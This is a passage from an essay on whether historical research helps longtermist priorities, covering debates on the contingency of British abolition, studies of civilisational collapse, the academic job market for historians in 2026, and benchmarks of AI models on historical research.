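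The main argument against Brown is economic. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery had helped pay for the Industrial Revolution, and that British industrialists then turned against slavery once it no longer served their interests. Brown told 80,000 Hours that many economic historians now think British slavery would have thrived if Parliament had left the trade alone. He knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. But he accepts that historians have not settled how industrialisation and abolition were connected, and that the British elite was becoming less committed to slavery by the 1820s.

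Others argue that people come to care more about freedom and cruelty as they grow richer and better educated. Brown replies that Rome and the wealthiest European countries of the 18th century were deeply committed to slavery. He also thinks the argument may reverse cause and effect, since the antislavery movement spread ideas of equality and prepared the way for campaigns for women's rights. He responds to the suggestion that machines would have made slaves unnecessary by saying that owners also used slaves as servants, soldiers and officials, and for sex.

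These replies make it hard to believe that wealth or machinery guaranteed abolition, but they don't show that abolition was improbable. Brown has described his own view in different ways. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes were "very unlikely", but in the other interview he said he was only denying that abolition was a natural part of modernisation, not calling it unlikely. In both he stressed that nobody can know what would otherwise have happened.

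In its summary of the interview, 80,000 Hours also argues that if abolition had been inevitable, several independent movements should have arisen over the centuries, yet only one lasted. This argument is weaker than it looks, because later movements could no longer arise independently once Britain had begun to suppress slavery abroad. Enslaved people in Haiti also began a successful revolution in 1791, and Brown counts slave revolts as opposition to slavery.

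William MacAskill used Brown's research in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The review *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future* explains that he values a long-term change by multiplying how good it is, how long it lasts, and how unlikely it was to happen anyway. If Brown is right, abolition does well on all three. MacAskill also believes that civilisation can still be changed but will soon become fixed, perhaps because of advanced AI, so values that people promote now could last for a very long time.

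HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) observes that MacAskill cares less about how the abolitionist movement succeeded than about why it arose. How it succeeded is at least as useful a question for people who want to start a movement. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* quotes a passage explaining that MacAskill's account omits most resistance by enslaved people and focuses on events that seem unexpected, because its subject is contingency. A history focused on surprises will make the outcome look more accidental than a full history would. Asterisk's review, *What We Owe The Future*, doubts that abolition counts as a longtermist achievement even on MacAskill's own terms.

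Even if an outcome was contingent, people may not have been able to steer it. Brown thinks that if Thomas Clarkson, a leading campaigner, had died of smallpox at six, the movement would have developed differently, but that nobody can say how. If so much depended on one child's health, planning the result would have been very hard. The campaigners wrongly expected slavery to decline steadily once the slave trade ended. Later, European governments used the fight against slavery as an excuse for colonising Africa, a consequence few people would have foreseen in 1787.

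In Brown's account, moral arguments against slavery had existed for centuries, but abolition advanced when influential people also found the cause useful. Campaigners today can look for such allies for their own causes without knowing whether abolition was inevitable.

### Collapse and recovery

There are more cases of collapse to study, though none resembles the catastrophe longtermists fear most. In a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez asked whether the collapse of civilisation would lead directly to human extinction. She considered catastrophes killing 50%, 90% and 99.99% of the world's population, and judged extinction within about a generation unlikely in every case.

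Even the worst of these would leave roughly 800,000 people. Rodriguez expected survivors to live for a while on the food and goods left behind, which would give them time to learn to farm and fish. They would also probably be scattered in many groups, and humanity would die out only if every group failed. This argument covers only survival, and rebuilding an industrial economy would be much less certain.

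Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risks at the University of Cambridge, takes a longer and gloomier view in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He uses historical databases and archaeological findings to cover the rise and fall of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. His "Goliaths" are states and empires built on domination. In his account, growing inequality weakens a Goliath as elites fight over power and ordinary people get poorer, until a war, an epidemic or a change in climate brings it down. Many people were better off afterwards because they no longer had to support their rulers.

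Kemp does not expect ordinary people to fare as well in a future collapse. A Roman farmer could go on farming when the empire fell, but most people today depend on distant suppliers for food, power and medicine. Governments also have nuclear weapons, which they might use as order broke down.

Rodriguez and Kemp can both be right, since a collapse could be terrible without killing everyone. Kemp's comparison can help show what makes states fragile, but it includes no global collapse, and adding more regional ones would not fix that. When one state fell in the past, surviving neighbours could trade with its people, take them in or conquer them, but a global collapse would leave no outsiders to do so.

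We can learn most from past collapses about processes that don't depend on outside help, such as how inequality weakens a government or how villages manage without one. We can learn much less about whether survivors could restart modern industry. Rodriguez addresses that question more directly by asking what people would have left and what they could do with it, although this approach depends on guesses about conditions nobody has experienced.

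### Whether the studies changed decisions

No government, AI company or funder is known to have changed a decision because of any of these studies. That fits the view of those forum commenters who expected history to supply material for other researchers rather than guide action directly. MacAskill built an argument on Brown's work, and Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control that Zaidi and Dafoe had described. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons for new readers.

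People with power use historical comparisons. Hatz notes that OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body like the IAEA in 2023, and that others have called for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. But these are the best-known episodes in nuclear history, so nobody needed new research to think of them. Most of the studies in her review that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress how badly the model fits. Hatz argues that scholars should keep examining the analogy because policymakers will invoke it anyway. Historians could then be useful as critics, if decision-makers consult them before settling on a plan.

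A case study's influence is easy to miss, because an official who drops a bad idea after reading it may never say so. Researchers could test for influence better by asking the people who drafted AI proposals what they had read, and what they changed as a result, than by counting citations.

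## Who does this work, and whether it is a career in 2026

### Historians, other academics and amateurs

Longtermists take much of their history from professors who were not writing for them. Christopher Leslie Brown published *Moral Capital* in 2006 and Ian Morris published *Why the West Rules—For Now* in 2010, before longtermism had a name. Research on longtermists' own questions usually came from people trained in other fields.

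| Training | Examples | Usual employer |
|---|---|---|
| History | Brown, Morris, Tom Moynihan | Universities |
| Economics and economic history | Mokyr, Allen, Hanson | Universities |
| Philosophy and political science | MacAskill, Ord, Dafoe | University research institutes |
| Little or no formal training in history | Grace, Roodman, Harris | Small nonprofits and one large funder |

Some projects cross these lines. The study of the Baruch Plan paired Zaidi, a historian of technology, with Dafoe, a political scientist.

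Moynihan is the clearest example of a historian who chose a longtermist subject. He finished a doctorate at Oxford in 2018 and published *X-Risk*, a history of how people came to realise that humanity could die out, in 2020. He found that hardly anyone in the West could conceive of this before the 18th century, and that religion was only part of the reason. Many thinkers also accepted the principle of plenitude, the idea that whatever can happen will happen, again and again. If that were true, humanity would eventually reappear even if it vanished. Even Lucretius, a Roman poet with a largely materialist view of the world, wrote that no kind of creature could have a last member. The idea weakened as geologists came to believe that the Earth had gone for ages without complex life, which made it seem that intelligence was recent and might not return if it were lost.

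This is a good example of what training in history adds. Lucretius also wrote that the world would perish, so someone searching old texts for early warnings of extinction could easily credit him with the modern idea of it. Moynihan admits that the surviving record is as patchy as the fossil record, but says he would be refuted by a text from 300 BC that discussed humanity's future as fully as Toby Ord does. It is less clear what anyone should do differently because of the finding. It helps explain why longtermism appeared so late, and Moynihan hoped that knowing how ideas about the future had changed would improve people's predictions.

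In his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Moynihan said he would not advise the career for someone who wanted to be reliably useful. Historians looking for long-term patterns do not know beforehand what they will find, or whether it will matter. He said "maybe" for someone willing to take a big risk. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that most research careers are like this, with a few people making the important discoveries.

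A handful of people wrote Sentience Institute's case studies. Kelly Anthis wrote the one on British antislavery in 2017, and J. Mohorčich wrote the three on food and energy technologies between 2017 and 2019. Harris, who had an undergraduate degree in history, wrote those on American campaigns and then began another on prisoners' rights.

Open Philanthropy wanted history it could use as a funder. Its list of case studies on the history of philanthropy combines work it commissioned, work by its researcher Luke Muehlhauser, and older studies it found elsewhere. Michael Aird's 2021 *Collection of EA-associated historical case study research* includes this list and has only five main entries, the earliest from 2013. Aird left out forum posts and quantitative history and expected that he had forgotten a lot, so the true total is higher, but it is still small given how much the effective altruism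 movement talks about history.

### Whether anyone followed up

*Some history topics it might be very valuable to investigate* makes the complaint that others may have relied on brief analyses by non-historians, and that nobody followed these up. Aird allowed two exceptions. One was AI Impacts' study of sudden technological progress, which Aird thought might be more useful for decisions than most academic historians' work on the subject would have been. The other, which Harris suggested, was Sentience Institute's research. It followed a series of case studies by Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that recommends animal charities. The group later described its series as uneven in quality.

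Aird was right that non-historians, including Grace, Roodman and Garfinkel, did much of this work, but it is hard to show that anyone has based a big decision on it.

Researchers have also done more follow-up since Aird wrote. Garfinkel traced the population figures behind a famous growth model to their source, Sempere checked AI Impacts' results against another sample of technologies, and Zaidi and Dafoe published their study of the Baruch Plan. Later posts that link to *Some history topics it might be very valuable to investigate* include case studies on what helped people without a political voice, a reading list for a doctorate on moral progress, and a 2023 post by Rhyme, a "longtermist history consultancy", asking for research questions.

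But most of the people who followed up were not historians either. Garfinkel did the kind of source criticism that historians train for as a hobby. So the case for hiring a historian is weaker than Aird's observation suggests, at least when the sources are in print and in English. It is stronger for questions like Moynihan's, where the researcher has to know how people in another period thought.

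More rigour can also mean fewer readers. Harris worried that Sentience Institute's studies were so deep and careful that few people took the time to read them. A historian who answered Aird's complaint with a 400-page book might have the same problem.

### University posts

Most people who want to do this work as historians need a university to employ them, and universities are hiring fewer of them. The American Historical Association (2026) counted 425 jobs advertised through its careers service in the 2024–25 academic year, 16% fewer than the year before. Only 213 were tenured or tenure-track (permanent or likely to become so), down 20%.

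The number of people teaching history at American colleges fell by 16% between 2015 and 2024, to 19,860. The share of tenure-track openings in world and global history, the field closest to the study of large trends, fell from a fifth in 2021–22 to less than a tenth in 2024–25. But departments of area, ethnic and cultural studies, which often hire historians, have nearly tripled their teaching staff since 2000, though nobody knows how many of those jobs went to people with history doctorates.

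American universities awarded 719 history doctorates in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Humanities research doctorate recipients*. That is more than three for every tenured or tenure-track job advertised in 2024–25, before counting earlier graduates who were still looking for one. The median graduate had taken 7 years from starting the doctoral programme, or 9.3 from starting graduate school, and was almost 34.

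Academic history jobs are no easier to get in Britain. *Historians, PhDs and Jobs in 2026* (Waddell, 2026) reports that British universities employed 3,560 history staff in 2024/25, the fewest for about a decade, and awarded 650 history doctorates. If each of those staff stayed for 30 years and universities replaced everyone who left, there would be about 120 openings a year. Actual turnover is higher because many posts are temporary, but people who leave those posts then compete for the next ones.

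History departments mostly advertise for specialists in a particular country or region, which is a further difficulty for someone who wants to study collapse or long-run growth. In 2024–25, 39% of American tenure-track openings were for historians of the United States. A longtermist might have to spend years building a reputation in a narrower field before turning to the questions that led them into history.

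### Jobs outside history departments

Two Oxford institutes where researchers did or presented this kind of work have shut down. Moynihan was affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's largest risks and prospects, and Harris presented work on historical turning points at the Global Priorities Institute.

80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would focus on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. It would keep its older articles online but do little or no research into careers outside AI. This did not rule out history, because when choosing topics its staff would ask how much the work would help AI go better. A study of arms races might help more than a study of Rome.

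In October 2026, the 80,000 Hours archive on the historian path held ten podcasts, one career review and one blog post. The blog post was the original 2020 list and the review dated from 2021, so the archive had gained no new written advice in five years. Four of the podcasts were interviews with historians, the last of them with Morris in October 2023. Five more episodes were added after February 2025, and four of those are about AI, including one on whether AI systems should have legal rights.

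The nearest current alternative is macrostrategy research. In its April 2026 review, 80,000 Hours guesses that only dozens of people work full-time on AI-relevant macrostrategy. The review lists history, philosophy, economics and physics among the useful backgrounds, and 80,000 Hours considers research ability far more important than subject. Employers often do not require a doctorate. 80,000 Hours thinks philosophy may be the easiest way into macrostrategy at a university, because it gives students more freedom.

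The review also lists the lack of historical precedent as a reason why progress may be hard. If AI has few useful precedents, people hoping to contribute as historians have less to find. They could still work on narrower questions that do have precedents, such as how inspectors verify a treaty or how long secrets last, but history would then be a supporting skill in a job about AI.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, has hired people on roughly those terms. Its *Research Scholar* page lists history, computer science and law among past recruits' backgrounds. The post lasts 12 months, cannot be renewed, and usually pays £75,000 to £95,000 in London. Applicants need some familiarity with AI governance but no particular degree. Scholars can then apply for a two-year renewable research fellowship. For a history graduate, this is a much quicker way to test this career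 than a doctorate, though GovAI does not say how many historians it has taken.

Government is another route, and Julian Gewirtz, a historian of modern China, reached AI policy through it. Expertise on China is useful to officials for many reasons besides AI, so his example is a better argument for studying a country or institution that governments care about than for specializing in the fall of empires.

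### A doctorate begun in 2026

Someone who started a history doctorate in the United States in autumn 2026 and took the median time would finish in 2033. That may be too late, depending on how fast AI develops. In a May 2026 interview, Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, described three scenarios for when AI will be able to do AI research by itself, which could speed up progress in everything else.

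| Todd's scenario | When AI could do AI research | The student at that point |
|---|---|---|
| People at the leading AI companies are right | Within a couple of years, with AGI perhaps between 2028 and 2030 | Still working on the doctorate |
| Bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay it | Early 2030s | Finishing, or looking for a first job |
| Current methods stop working or become too expensive | Possibly decades away | Well into a career |

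Todd cited an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that there is a 60% chance of this happening by the end of 2028. If Clark is right, the student would probably still be a few years from finishing. The research might still be useful afterwards, but it would have lost much of its value as preparation.

Todd still thinks many younger people should aim at somewhat later scenarios, in which they would have time to build skills and contacts, rather than plan only for the next three years. A new graduate can do little in that time, whereas someone who spends ten years rising through government might be 10 or even 100 times as able to help.

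This is the best argument for starting long training now, but it fits a history doctorate poorly. The official in Todd's example gains influence every year, while most of a historian's influence comes after the degree and depends on getting one of very few jobs. The degree is most useful if AI stalls for decades. In the middle scenario, a student could improve the odds by choosing a thesis that is useful before it is finished, such as one on how governments controlled an earlier technology, and publishing parts along the way.

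People who are unsure can try the work first. 80,000 Hours recommends that people considering macrostrategy choose a question and spend 10 or 20 hours on it. Would-be historians could do the same to learn whether they enjoy the research and whether anyone wants the result.

### AI as a historian

Seven years is also long enough for AI to change the job. In 2025 Microsoft researchers ranked occupations by how much their work overlapped with what people already used AI for. Historians ranked second in the July version, behind interpreters and translators.

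The ranking is less alarming than it sounds. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024 and matched them to 332 general work activities, such as gathering information. For each activity that came up often enough, the paper combined how often Copilot completed the task with how often it could handle at least a moderate share of that kind of work. It then weighted the result by the activity's importance to each occupation. A schoolchild's question about Napoleon could therefore raise the score for historians. The score reflects that historians gather, explain and write up information, which chatbots do well. The paper did not test whether Copilot could do a historian's research, and its data come from models now more than two years old.

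Tests from 2026 come closer to the real work. For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had historians write 400 questions about China's imperial civil service examinations, with 10,891 criteria for marking the answers. Even the best of the 18 models struggled with complex research questions. The researchers also tried using AI to help write the reference answers, but it misread technical terms and could not reliably work out the unstated subjects of sentences in ancient texts, so historians wrote them all. Historians also make mistakes; one sample question dates the 46th year of the Qianlong emperor's reign to 1749 instead of 1781.

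Models do very well on easier material. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) found that they scored close to full marks on Poland's school-leaving history exam. When they did make mistakes, they either placed things in the wrong period or took what a source said as information about the past without considering who had written it and why. The second kind of mistake would be serious in research on collapse or slavery, where much of the evidence comes from people with something to gain.

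Stronger models have come out since the Chinese test, and the gap may already be smaller. Gao and colleagues also discarded questions when historians disagreed too much to settle on a marking scheme. Those are often the questions longtermists care about, such as whether abolition was inevitable, so a model could pass the test and still be no help with them.

Some researchers want to use AI to study these questions. In November 2025 Philip Torr, an Oxford engineering professor, won a fellowship from Schmidt Sciences to build a "digital co-historian". According to Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025), the system would help scholars search large archives, fill gaps in records and test rival explanations, including of why some societies last and others collapse. This work is close to the career 80,000 Hours proposed in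 2020, though the fellowship went to an engineer. The announcement describes what Torr hopes to build and is not evidence that the system will work.

AI also lets historians do a kind of research they could not do before. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained only on text from before a 1913 cutoff, and suggests showing it later events to see how it responds. Because the training text contains nothing about the First World War, researchers could use such a model to test forecasting methods with less risk of hindsight. They would need someone who knew the period to judge the answers. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of whether models can write as someone from a given time and place would have, cautions that a model trained on old texts may not capture how the people who wrote them thought. Most people in 1913 also left little writing that could be used to train a model.

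For now, AI replaces quick summaries more than careful studies. In 2020 Aird thought there was room for syntheses of existing scholarship aimed at effective altruists. A chatbot can now draft one in minutes, but someone still has to notice when it has relied on a bad source, and people who know a period well are better placed to do that.

That advantage may not produce more jobs. In the same interview with Qureshi, Todd pointed out that automating part of a job often increases employment in it. Radiologists, for example, are in greater demand even though AI reads scans well, because reading scans takes only about a third of their time. But hospitals hire more radiologists when there are more patients to treat, whereas universities hire historians largely to teach. In the American Midwest, where history departments have shrunk most, the number of history graduates fell by half between 2012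 and 2024.
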